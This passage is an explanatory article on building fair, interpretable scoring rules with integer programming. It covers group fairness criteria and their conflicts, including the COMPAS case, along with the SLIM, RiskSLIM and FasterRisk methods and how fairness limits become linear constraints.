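# Fair scoring rules built by integer programming: methods, trade-offs and comparison with corrected black-box models

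## What is a scoring rule, and when does it treat groups fairly?

A scoring rule is a predictive model that a person can work out on paper. It gives small whole-number points, positive or negative, for a few features of a case, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification* (Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet, 2023) reprints a five-line rule for identifying poisonous mushrooms. The rule adds 4 points for a green spore print, 2 for a grooved stalk and 2 for growing in clusters. It subtracts 2 for broad gills and 4 for a smell of almond, a smell of anise or no smell. It classifies a mushroom as poisonous if the total is above 3. A foul-smelling mushroom with a green spore print and broad gills that grows in a cluster scores 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the rule classifies it as poisonous.

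Rouzot and colleagues also fitted a rule that uses the same arithmetic to sort customers into four market segments, A to D. Because there are more than two segments, each has its own column of points, and the rule assigns a customer to the segment with the highest total.

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 9 | −9 | 2 | 1 |
| Graduated | 9 | 9 | 9 | |
| Has ever married | | −9 | | |
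| Work experience of one year or less | −9 | 6 | | −4 |
| Belongs to customer category 6 | −9 | | 9 | 9 |
| Low spending score | | | | 9 |

A married graduate with five years of work experience and a low spending score, who is not in category 6, has totals of 18 for A, −9 for B, 11 for C and 10 for D, so the rule puts her in A. If she were in category 6, her total for A would fall to 9, while C would rise to 20 and D to 19, so the rule would put her in C. She can add up the points herself and see which line changed the result.

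*Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces such tables to Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 scored prison inmates to predict who would succeed on parole. Lenders use them to judge credit risk. In intensive care, where doctors may need an estimate at the bedside within minutes, they routinely use scores built from vital signs and laboratory results. Traditionally, a panel of experts set the points by judgement, as with APACHE I, a 1981 severity score for intensive care, or statisticians fitted a regression model and rounded its coefficients to whole numbers, as with SAPS II, a later intensive care score. A newer method uses an optimisation program to choose the whole numbers.

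### Points, probabilities and black boxes

The mushroom rule gives a yes or a no. A risk score uses the same kind of table but converts the total into a probability, say a 30% chance of dying in hospital. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes the two by what the fitting procedure minimises, which is the number of people misclassified for a yes-or-no rule and a measure of the error in the stated probabilities for a risk score. Choosing a cut-off turns a risk score into a yes-or-no rule. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) explains that a cut-off of one half gives the fewest errors, which makes it the best choice if a false alarm is as bad as a missed case. If false alarms are worse, the best cut-off is higher.

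A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow from input to output, as with a large ensemble of decision trees. A model with a simple output can still be a black box. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, gives each person a score from 1 to 10. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) reports that COMPAS draws on more than 100 factors, so nobody could work out the score by adding up a short list of points.

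### Five ways to compare two groups

Whether a model treats groups fairly depends on which of its results we compare. Suppose a hospital uses a rule to flag patients for urgent treatment, and later learns which patients were really in danger. The figures below are made up, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In danger and flagged (true positives) | 40 | 15 |
| In danger but missed (false negatives) | 10 | 5 |
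| Not in danger but flagged (false positives) | 10 | 12 |
| Not in danger and not flagged (true negatives) | 40 | 68 |

Half of group 1 was in danger, compared with a fifth of group 2. These shares are the groups' base rates. The attribute that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called the sensitive attribute. Five criteria recur in work on fair scoring rules, and each requires a different rate to be equal across groups.

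| Criterion | What must be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of everyone flagged | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: share flagged among those in danger | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate: share flagged among those not in danger | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Equalized odds | Both the true and the false positive rate | 80% and 20% | 75% and 15% | 5 (the larger gap) |
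| Equal overall error | Share of everyone misclassified | 20% | 17% | 3 |

Equal opportunity can also be defined by the false negative rate, the share of endangered patients whom the rule misses, because this rate and the true positive rate add up to 100%. Here the rule misses 20% of these patients in group 1 and 25% in group 2.

Exact equality is rarely attainable on real data, so practitioners set a tolerance, which is the largest gap they will accept. The hospital's rule meets every criterion in the table except statistical parity at a tolerance of 5 percentage points, but meets none at 2 points. For the customer table above, Rouzot and colleagues allowed women and everyone else to differ by at most 1 percentage point in how often the rule recognised true members of segment A. The finished table had a gap of 0.57 points and put about 45% of customers in the right one of the four segments.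 Some people limit the ratio between two groups' rates instead of the difference. Group 2's flagging rate is 54% of group 1's, well below the 80% that appears in discussions of American discrimination law.

Statistical parity needs no record of who was really in danger, so it can be used when the true outcome is unknown or past decisions have distorted the record. But it ignores who should be flagged. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies statistical parity, yet its careless hires give their group a bad track record. When base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity. The error-based criteria avoid both problems but depend on reliable outcome data. Equal error rates measured against a biased record of arrests, for example, are little evidence of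 fairness.

It also matters whether a flag helps or harms the person flagged. The hospital patient is harmed by a false negative, because treatment is withheld, so equal opportunity is the criterion that protects patients who are wrongly passed over. A court rule harms defendants when it wrongly marks them as high risk, which is a false positive, and predictive equality protects them from that error.

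### Why the criteria collide

People also reasonably want groups to have equal precision, which is the share of flagged people who are true positives. When precision is equal, a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to. In the made-up hospital, precision is 80% in group 1 (40 of 50) and 56% in group 2 (15 of 27).

No rule could give group 2 the same precision and error rates as group 1. If group 2 has group 1's error rates, the rule flags 80% of the 20 endangered patients (16 people) and 20% of the 80 others (also 16), so precision falls to 50%. To reach 80% precision while keeping the true positive rate at 80%, the rule can wrongly flag only 4 people, which means a false positive rate of 5%, a quarter of group 1's. Even if each rate may differ from group 1's by 5 points, the best precision group 2 can reach is about 59%.

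Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the general relation into one equation. With base rate p,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

This follows from counting the flags in each group. The share of the group flagged correctly is p times the true positive rate, the share flagged wrongly is (1 − p) times the false positive rate, and precision fixes the ratio between these shares. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different p, their false positive rates cannot match unless the rule raises no false alarms or never flags anyone correctly.

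Chouldechova was explaining a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high-risk by the tool. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that its precision was equal across the two groups, and both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom Chouldechova analysed, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, the equation shows that if precision and the true positive rate are equal across the groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants must be about 1.6 times that for white defendants. Redesigning the model could not have removed this conflict, but it could have changed how much each group was affected.

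*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows the corresponding result for risk scores. It considers three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, meaning that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. People who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the hospital example, calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, which is 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. If endangered patients have average score h in both groups and the others have average score l, then 0.5h + 0.5l = 0.5 and 0.2h + 0.8l = 0.2. The only solution is h = 1 and l = 0, which is a perfect predictor.

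Statistical parity also conflicts with equalized odds when the groups' base rates differ. If a rule flags 80% of endangered patients and 20% of safe patients in both groups, it flags 50% of group 1 but 32% of group 2, because a larger share of group 1 is endangered. The overall shares would be equal only if the rule flagged endangered and safe patients at the same rate, which would make it no better than drawing lots. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends examining base rates before enforcing or relying on statistical parity. Psychologists and educators had found similar conflicts in school and employment tests by the 1970s, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They also show that if the two groups' data differ, a model can meet any finite list of criteria and still fail another.

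When a single cut-off turns scores into decisions, precision generally differs between groups, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated in each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) aims to fix this with a correction after training. Separate cut-offs can make precision equal, but they can worsen other fairness measures. Downey's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives an example using COMPAS scores for men and women. Predictive values are the same for both sexes if the cut-off is about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women, but the false positive rate is then 39% for men and 9% for women.

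How much this conflict matters in practice depends on how large a gap between groups is tolerated. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the gaps on all three conditions can be very small only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that gaps of 5 or even 10 percentage points are often acceptable, and that these leave much more room to meet all three conditions. They divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that stay within tolerance, over all pairs of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, combinations remained plentiful as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

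They then searched five real data sets for groups of people to flag that would satisfy all three limits at a precision of at most 70%. For predicting employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, such groups existed however many people were flagged. For a Ukrainian language exam, with base rates of 4% and 11%, there were none. Chouldechova's equation would lead one to expect this, because a difference of 6 points changes p / (1 − p) by a much larger proportion near zero than near one half. The search picked people whose outcomes were already known, which no model can do, so it shows only whether an approximately fair selection is mathematically possible. Whether a short table of points can find that selection from the features alone has to be tested on each data set.

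### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

Withholding sex or race from a model tends not to make it fair. Barocas and colleagues explain that many ordinary features correlate slightly with the sensitive attribute, and a model with enough of them can reconstruct it. For example, a person's whole browsing history is strong evidence of their sex, even though a visit to one website is weak evidence. A seven-line scoring table has room for far fewer such features, so short scoring rules might avoid this problem.

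Yang and colleagues tested five scoring rules in common use that grade the severity of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. None of the five uses sex as an input. They tested the rules on the records of 2,021 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a widely used research database, with death in hospital as the outcome. The gaps below are absolute differences between men and women, in percentage points.

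| Score | Accuracy | Gap in share flagged | Gap in false negative rate | Gap in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS II | 74.4% | 0.64 | 11.35 | 2.35 |
| LODS | 73.6% | 3.23 | 7.72 | 1.11 |
| SOFA | 72.1% | 3.29 | 3.51 | 0.81 |
| qSOFA | 63.0% | 4.22 | 5.30 | 0.52 |
| SIRS | 55.7% | 0.11 | 10.31 | 4.09 |

SAPS II is the most accurate of the five scores and flags men and women at almost the same rate, but among patients who died, it missed men more often than women by 11.35 percentage points. The two scores with the smallest gaps in statistical parity, SIRS and SAPS II, have the two largest gaps in false negative rates. An auditor who looked only at the share flagged would have picked out the wrong scores. The figures come from a single database, and a false negative rate counts only the patients who died, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve some caution. Still, one clear case is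 enough to show that a rule that doesn't use sex can fail one sex more often than the other.

Leaving a group attribute out of a scoring rule can cause errors. If the same symptoms indicate different risks in men and women, a rule that ignores sex must misjudge the risk for at least one group. Yang and colleagues allowed sex as an input to their sepsis scores because there may be medical reasons to use it. In lending or hiring, the law may forbid this.

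If omitting the sensitive attribute is not enough, developers can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training to remove their link with the sensitive attribute. In-processing imposes the fairness criterion while the model is being fitted. Post-processing changes a finished model's outputs or cut-offs until the criterion holds. Integer programs that build fair scoring rules use in-processing, which can give the most accurate result for a given criterion but requires the raw data and control over the training. Post-processing works on any black-box model, even one bought from a supplier who reveals nothing about it, but it usually sets different cut-offs for different groups and therefore requires data on each person's group membership.

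## How does an integer program choose the points?

A mixed integer program (MIP) describes the desired scoring table in formulas. General software called a solver, such as Gurobi or CPLEX, then searches for the best table. It rules out most of the others in bulk, because there are too many to try one by one. With points from −5 to 5 for ten features, there are 11¹⁰ possible tables, about 26 billion, even before choosing a cut-off.

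A mixed-integer program (MIP) has three parts. The variables are the quantities the solver sets, and some of them must be whole numbers. The objective is the quantity to minimise, such as the number of errors. The constraints are conditions every solution must meet.

### Branch and bound

Suppose a clinic needs at least five test kits. A supplier sells packs of three for €5 and packs of two for €4. The variables are the numbers of packs of each kind, and the objective is the total cost. Solvers find the cheapest order using a method called branch and bound.

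1. **Relax.** The solver drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem. Packs of three are cheaper per kit, so the relaxed answer is 1⅔ packs of three for €8.33.
2. **Bound.** The relaxed problem allows every real order and some impossible ones, so no real order can cost less than €8.33.
3. **Split.** A real order contains either at most one pack of three or at least two. The solver treats these as two separate problems, called branches. In the first, the relaxed answer is one pack of each kind for €9. These are whole numbers, so this is a real order and the best found so far.
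4. **Prune.** In the second branch, even the relaxed answer costs €10. Nothing there can beat €9, so the solver discards the whole branch.

Rounding 1⅔ up to 2 would have produced the €10 order.

A solver that runs out of time reports an optimality gap, which is the difference between the cost of the best solution found and the bound, divided by that cost. After step 3 the gap is (9 − 8.33) / 9, or 7.4%, because the unexplored branch might still contain an order costing €8.33. After step 4 the gap is zero, which proves that €9 is the lowest possible cost.

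The number of branches can double with every yes-or-no variable, and choosing a short table of whole-number points is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Vidal and Ferry stress that many real cases can still be solved. They cite experiments in which solvers became a thousand to a million times faster after the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware.

### SLIM, line by line

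Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, introduced a program called SLIM, which produced the five-line mushroom rule. It starts from N people whose outcomes are known. For each person, y is +1 if they had the outcome and −1 if they did not. The person's total is an intercept plus the points for each feature:

total = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_P x_P

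Here x₁ is 1 if the person has the first feature and 0 otherwise, and w₁ is the number of points for it. The rule flags everyone whose total is above zero. An intercept of −3 in the program therefore becomes a cut-off of 3 in the printed table.

The first constraint restricts each w to a finite set of whole numbers, say −5 to 5. The second gives each person an error variable e, which must be 0 or 1, and links it to the total:

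M × e ≥ 0.1 − y × total

The product y × total is positive when the rule classifies the person correctly. If the rule is wrong, the right-hand side is positive and e has to be 1. Otherwise e can be 0, and the solver sets it to 0 because the objective counts errors. The margin of 0.1 makes a total of exactly zero count as an error.

M is a constant large enough that setting e = 1 satisfies the constraint however wrong the total is, which is why this is called a big-M constraint. If there are three yes-or-no features and the intercept also ranges from −5 to 5, the worst case for a person with all three features is that the intercept and each feature contribute 5 points in the wrong direction. Then y × total is −20, so M must be at least 0.1 + 20 = 20.1. For a person with only one of the features, 10.1 is enough.

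Setting M to a million for everyone would make the bounds almost useless, because the relaxed problem allows e to be a fraction. If this person's total is wrong by one point, e need only be 1.1 / 20.1 = 0.055, so the relaxed problem counts about a twentieth of an error. With M at a million, it would count about a millionth. SLIM limits the points to a finite set, so its users can calculate the smallest safe M for each person. Even then, the first bound is weak. In the relaxed problem, a table with no points at all counts as only 0.1 / 20.1 = 0.005 of an error for this person, so the solver needs many splits before it can rule out a nearly perfect table.

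The third constraint counts the rows. Each feature has a variable u, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraint −5u ≤ w ≤ 5u forces its points to zero when u is 0. The objective then adds everything up:

minimise (sum of e) / N + C × (sum of u) + ε × (sum of the sizes of the points)

C is the penalty for each row in the table. If C is 0.01, a feature is included only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. If C is below 1 / (N × P), the penalty for all the rows together is smaller than the penalty for a single error, so the solver returns the most accurate table, or the shortest one if several are equally accurate.

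The last term removes common factors. A rule that gives 2 points for each of two features and flags totals above 2 makes the same decisions as one that gives 1 point for each and flags totals above 1. The last term adds a small penalty ε for each point, so the second rule has a lower penalty. ε must be too small to affect accuracy. With 1,000 people, one error adds 0.001 to the objective. Ten features can have at most 50 points between them, so with ε at 0.00001 the last term never exceeds 0.0005.

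### Why not round a regression?

The points in SAPS II are regression coefficients multiplied by 10 and rounded to the nearest whole number. A made-up example with 100 patients shows how rounding can go wrong.

| Fast pulse | Fever | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 12 | 18 |
| Yes | No | 21 | 14 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 6 |

Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, gives coefficients of 1.32 for a fast pulse and 0.51 for fever, with an intercept of −0.92. These values exactly reproduce the share of patients in danger in all four rows. Flagging patients whose total is above zero flags everyone with a fast pulse and misclassifies 36 patients.

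The rounded coefficients are 1, 1 and −1. Patients with only a fast pulse and patients with only a fever both total zero, although 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are in danger. The rounded rule must therefore flag both groups, making 42 errors, or neither, making 43.

With a very small C, SLIM would return a one-row table that gives 2 points for a fast pulse and flags totals above 1. This table makes 36 errors, and no rule based on these two features can make fewer, because the table already makes the majority decision in every row of the data. The directly optimised table is both shorter and more accurate than the rounded one.

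Doubling the coefficients before rounding would have given points of 3 and 1 with an intercept of −2, and brought the errors back down to 36. But Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *FasterRisk* that there are infinitely many multipliers to choose from. They also describe a problem with the lasso, a form of regression that statisticians often use to get a short table. It penalises large coefficients until some reach zero, but this also shrinks the coefficients that remain, so the model is distorted before rounding.

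Restricting points to whole numbers need not cost any accuracy on the training data if the range is wide enough. Ustun and Rudin proved that for any linear classifier with real-valued weights, some table with points from −Λ to Λ makes no more training errors, provided that

Λ > (length of the longest feature vector × √P) / (2 × distance from the boundary to the nearest person)

P is the number of weights, and the boundary is where the classifier's total is zero. The proof scales the weights up and rounds them to a grid fine enough that nobody crosses the boundary. With nine yes-or-no features and an intercept, the longest possible vector has length √10, so the right-hand side is at most 5 divided by the distance. If the nearest person is 0.5 from the boundary, points up to 11 are enough. If the distance is 0.05, the guarantee requires points above 100, which are hard to add up at a bedside.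 A corollary shows that ignoring the k − 1 people nearest the boundary allows a coarser grid and adds at most k − 1 errors.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, extended the theorem to rules with several cut-offs. They note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so small points may do just as well, and they advise against using the formula to choose the range. The theorem covers only the people in the training data, and it guarantees that a good table exists without making it easier to find. It also compares the table only with other linear classifiers, so a black-box model that uses combinations of features could still be more accurate.

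### Adding practical requirements

Hospitals and courts usually care about what is in a scoring table as well as how accurate it is. SLIM can express many of their requirements with one extra constraint each, using variables it already has.

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| At most five rows | Sum of u ≤ 5 |
| Hypertension must not lower the score | w for hypertension ≥ 0 |
| Include heart attack or hypertension only if stroke is included | u for heart attack + u for hypertension ≤ 2 × u for stroke |
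| Include "male" or "female", but not both | u for male + u for female ≤ 1 |
| Never use postcode | u for postcode = 0 |
| False positive rate of at most 20% | Sum of e over people without the outcome ≤ 0.2 × their number |

In the third line, leaving out stroke makes the right-hand side zero, so the other two features must be left out too. The last line uses the error variables, which Yang and colleagues and Rouzot and colleagues also use to limit differences between groups.

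Doctors can build their preferences into the score by adjusting the penalty for adding a row. If they prefer one feature to another, they can set the penalty for the second 0.02 higher, and the solver will choose it only if it improves accuracy by at least two percentage points more than would otherwise be required. A feature with many missing values can carry an extra penalty equal to the share of values missing.

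Ustun and Rudin used several of these constraints with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital. They had records of 1,922 patients with 33 yes-or-no features, and 76.9% had obstructive sleep apnea, which interrupts breathing during sleep. The doctors wanted to catch as many cases as possible with a false positive rate of at most 20%, no more than five features, and no points that contradicted known risk factors. The program weighted one missed case more heavily than all the false alarms together, and the false positive limit stopped it from flagging everyone. After an hour it produced this table, which predicts sleep apnea if a patient's points total more than 1.

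| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

The paper summarizes the table as predicting apnea in a man who is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30, and in a woman who has an index of at least 40 and is either 60 or over or hypertensive. This summary omits a woman of 60 with hypertension. She scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the table predicts apnea whatever her body mass index.

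In tests on patients held back from training, SLIM's tables caught 61.4% of cases, with a false positive rate of 20.9%, slightly over the limit because the limit was enforced only on the training data. Of the eight other methods, only the lasso and the closely related elastic net met all the doctors' conditions. They caught 29.3% and 44.2% of cases, although the lasso also raised far fewer false alarms. Both needed at least eight features to match SLIM. Ridge regression, which had no limit on length and used 30 features, caught 66.0% at almost the same false positive rate as SLIM, so the doctors' restrictions reduced the share of cases caught by about five percentage points.

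SLIM needed one program per table to meet these conditions. Ustun and Rudin also tried 39,000 lasso settings, and only 4.8% met the doctors' conditions. In a separate test on eight public data sets, they limited CPLEX to ten minutes per program. CPLEX proved its tables optimal for four of the data sets, including one with 8,124 mushrooms and 113 features. These results date from 2015, so they are weak evidence about the limits of current solvers.

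### RiskSLIM: from points to probabilities

SLIM counts every error as 1, whether the total misses the cut-off by one point or by ten. This suits a yes-or-no rule but gives no reason to trust the total as a measure of risk. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, therefore built RiskSLIM, which keeps the whole-number points and the price per row but converts the total into a probability:

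risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

In this formula e is the constant 2.718. A total of 0 means a risk of 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. RiskSLIM minimises the average logistic loss rather than the number of errors. Each person's loss is log(1 + e^(−y × total)). Someone with a total of 2 has a loss of 0.13 if they have the outcome and 2.13 if they do not, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

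The logistic loss is a curve, but MIP solvers work best with straight lines, so RiskSLIM approximates the curve with tangents, called cutting planes. Because the curve bends upwards, every tangent lies on or below it, and a set of tangents gives a lower estimate of the loss. For a person who has the outcome, the tangents at totals of 0 and 2 give an estimate of 0.25 at a total of 1, where the true loss is 0.31. Adding the tangent at 1 makes the estimate exact there. The method is named for the case with several features, where the tangents are planes.

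A simple version of the method solves the approximate problem to proven optimality, adds a tangent at the solution and starts again. Each round is harder than the last. On artificial data with 50,000 people and 20 features, this version stalled in its 86th round and had only a poor table after six hours. RiskSLIM runs a single branch-and-bound search and adds a tangent whenever the search reaches a whole-number solution. On the same data, it came within 10% of the best possible objective in nine minutes, after adding 4,655 tangents. The solver uses the training data only to compute new tangents, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of people, but it grows much faster with the number of features.

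The bounds also help the people who set the requirements. When the gap is zero, no other table that meets the requirements has a lower loss on the training data, so if the table performs badly on that data, they have to relax a requirement or find better features. If a rounded table performs badly, they cannot tell whether the rounding or the requirements caused it.

### FasterRisk: speed without a proof

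*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists four approaches: exact optimisation, approximation by linear programming, more sophisticated rounding and computer-aided exploration. FasterRisk, a three-step method by Liu and colleagues, also rounds regression coefficients, but it searches for a good multiplier and a good order in which to round them.

First, it looks for an accurate logistic regression with few features and real-valued coefficients between −5 and 5. It adds one feature at a time and keeps the ten best models of each size. Second, it swaps single features in and out of the best model and collects the alternatives whose loss is within a set limit, typically 30% above that of the best model. These alternatives are a sample of the near-optimal set, which contains all the models that are almost as good as the best. Third, it tries about 20 multipliers on each model. For each multiplier,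 it rounds the coefficients one by one, so that later choices can compensate for earlier rounding errors. It then keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The printed table still contains small whole numbers, because we apply the multiplier only when converting the total to a probability. For the made-up patients, doubling and rounding gave 3 points for a fast pulse, 1 for fever and an intercept of −2. If we halve each total before converting it, the four groups have predicted risks of 27%, 38%, 62% and 73%, compared with true shares of 29%, 40%, 60% and 71%.

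Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how much loss the rounding can add. This limit is largest when the coefficients lie halfway between whole numbers. They did not prove that the final table is the best possible, so FasterRisk reports no optimality gap. Its three steps enforce a maximum length and a range of points, but not if-then conditions or a limit on the difference between groups.

In 2022 tests by its developers, FasterRisk finished within minutes. RiskSLIM, limited to 15 minutes, ran out of time on the COMPAS data for any table with more than two features. FasterRisk's tables also had a higher AUC, which is the chance that a random person with the outcome gets a higher score than a random person without it. Part of the advantage came from the multipliers, which RiskSLIM did not use, so the comparison does not show that heuristics beat exact search on the same problem.

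FasterRisk's collection of alternative tables may matter as much as its speed. Two of its tables for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant share four rows with identical points. The fifth row is an oval shape in one and an age of 45 or over in the other. Their AUCs on new patients were 0.853 and 0.859, so a clinic could choose between them on medical grounds.

### Optimising the decision

A risk score can have good probabilities on average and still be unreliable near the cut-off where people use it. Chi and Birbil therefore wrote a program that maximises net benefit, a measure of how useful the resulting decisions are. At a cut-off of probability p,

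net benefit = (true positives) / N − (false positives) / N × p / (1 − p)

A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% implicitly accepts nine false positives for each true positive, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. If a rule correctly flags 8 people out of 100 and wrongly flags 18, its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 / 9 = 0.06, the same as if it had correctly flagged 6 people out of 100 with no false positives.

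The program adds up the net benefit over several cut-offs. It resembles SLIM but has a yes-or-no variable for each person at each cut-off and a whole-number threshold for each cut-off. From a public data set of 150,000 borrowers, it produced a five-row table that predicts serious payment problems within two years.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of available credit in use, rounded to one decimal place and capped at 1.5 | 10 × share |
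| Has paid late before | 9 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | 1 |
| Has a real estate loan | −1 |
| Age 52 or over | −2 |

A 40-year-old has three credit lines and no real estate loan, uses 30% of the available credit and has paid late before. The late payment adds 9 points to the 3 from the other factors, for a total of 12. In the accompanying table, totals of 10 to 14 correspond to a risk of 14.0%. Without the late payment, the total would be 3 and the risk 2.8%.

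Other researchers use other objectives. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026), for example, maximises a variant of the AUC. The choice of objective can make a large difference. When Chi and Birbil predicted who earns more than $50,000, SLIM had an AUC of 0.73 on new people, compared with 0.88 for both RiskSLIM and their own method. SLIM's lower AUC is unsurprising because it is built for a single cut-off, while the AUC measures ranking across all cut-offs.

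It is less clear that optimising net benefit improves it. Across eight public data sets, Chi and Birbil found no statistically significant difference in net benefit between their method and six alternatives, including RiskSLIM and ordinary logistic regression. Eight data sets may be too few to reveal a modest gain. On several of them, Gurobi also reached its ten-minute limit before proving that its table was the best, so a longer search might have found a better one. Their method's probabilities were significantly more accurate than those of the lasso and of XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees.

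## How is a fairness requirement written into the program?

SLIM has an error variable e for each person in the training data, which is 1 if the rule misclassifies them. Comparing groups also requires a variable f, which is 1 if the rule flags the person and 0 otherwise. The data show who had the outcome, so each variable determines the other, with f = 1 − e for people who had the outcome and f = e for people who did not.

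### Gaps as linear constraints

A solver for linear programs accepts constraints that only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. Group rates have this form. Group 1 of the made-up hospital has 100 patients whatever the rule does, so the share flagged is the sum of their f's divided by 100. Of these patients, 50 were in danger whatever points the rule assigns, so the true positive rate is the sum of those 50 patients' f's divided by 50.

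A limit of t on the gap can be written as two linear constraints, one requiring the difference to be at most t and the other requiring its negative to be at most t. Together they are equivalent to limiting the absolute value of the difference, which is not linear. In the table below, F is the number of patients flagged in a group, T is the number flagged among those in danger, and A is the number of false alarms.

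| Criterion | Linear constraints | Gap in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | F₁/100 − F₂/100 ≤ t and F₂/100 − F₁/100 ≤ t | 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23 |
| Equal opportunity | T₁/50 − T₂/20 ≤ t and T₂/20 − T₁/50 ≤ t | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |
| Equalized odds | Both constraints for equal opportunity, plus A₁/50 − A₂/80 ≤ t and A₂/80 − A₁/50 ≤ t | 0.05 for each rate |

Yang and colleagues write the same constraints with error variables. The number flagged in a group is the number in danger, minus those missed, plus the false alarms. For the hospital, the gap in statistical parity is therefore

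(0.50 − 0.20) + (10 − 10)/100 − (12 − 5)/100 = 0.30 + 0 − 0.07 = 0.23.

The 0.30 is the difference in base rates, which the rule cannot change. To reach parity, the rule has to offset this difference by missing more patients in group 1 or raising more false alarms in group 2.

The sensitive attribute only determines which patients enter which sum. The program needs each training patient's group, but the finished table can omit it. Where the law forbids using the attribute, Yang and colleagues add a constraint that sets its points to zero.

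Small groups make very tight tolerances impractical. Suppose 7 patients in one group and 11 in the other are in danger. The two true positive rates can be equal only at 0% or 100%, because no fraction in between is a whole number of both sevenths and elevenths. With a tolerance of zero, the rule would have to catch all 18 patients or none.

A program can include the constraints for several criteria at once. Even if the criteria conflict, the program has a solution, because a rule that flags nobody has no gap between groups in the share flagged, the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The solution may be useless, though. In the hospital example, the most accurate rule that exactly satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds flags nobody and misclassifies 70 of the 200 patients, compared with 37 for the original rule. Equal overall error is an exception because flagging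 nobody misclassifies 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so a program with a small tolerance for this gap may have no solution.

People with identical features always get the same decision, so one variable f can represent all of them. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes how to shrink a program this way by adding up their coefficients. In the earlier example with a fast pulse and fever, four variables could replace 100.

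### Ratios and precision

Some standards compare groups by a ratio. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites the "80 percent rule", or four-fifths rule, of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In hiring, a group's selection rate counts as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

Dividing one variable by another is not linear, but multiplying both sides by the denominator removes the division:

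F₂/100 ≥ 0.8 × F₁/100 and F₁/100 ≥ 0.8 × F₂/100

If the hospital flags 50 patients in group 1, it must flag at least 40 in group 2, where the original rule flags 27. A ratio requirement allows smaller differences when rates are low. If the rule flags 50% of one group, the other group's rate can be up to 10 percentage points lower, but if it flags 5%, the other rate can be only 1 point lower.

Equal precision cannot be rewritten this way. Precision is T / F, and both numbers depend on the rule. Multiplying out the requirement T₁/F₁ − T₂/F₂ ≤ t gives

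T₁ × F₂ − T₂ × F₁ ≤ t × F₁ × F₂,

which multiplies variables by each other. There is a way to turn a product of two yes-or-no variables into linear constraints, but it takes a new variable for each product. With 100 patients in each group, there are 10,000 pairs.

Keeping precision within a fixed range is easier. A minimum of 70% is a linear constraint, T ≥ 0.7 × F, and a maximum of 75% is linear too. Applying both limits to both groups takes four constraints and guarantees that their precision differs by at most 5 points. But the hospital has to choose the range in advance or solve the program once for each range it is willing to consider.

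### Penalty, tolerance or loss limit

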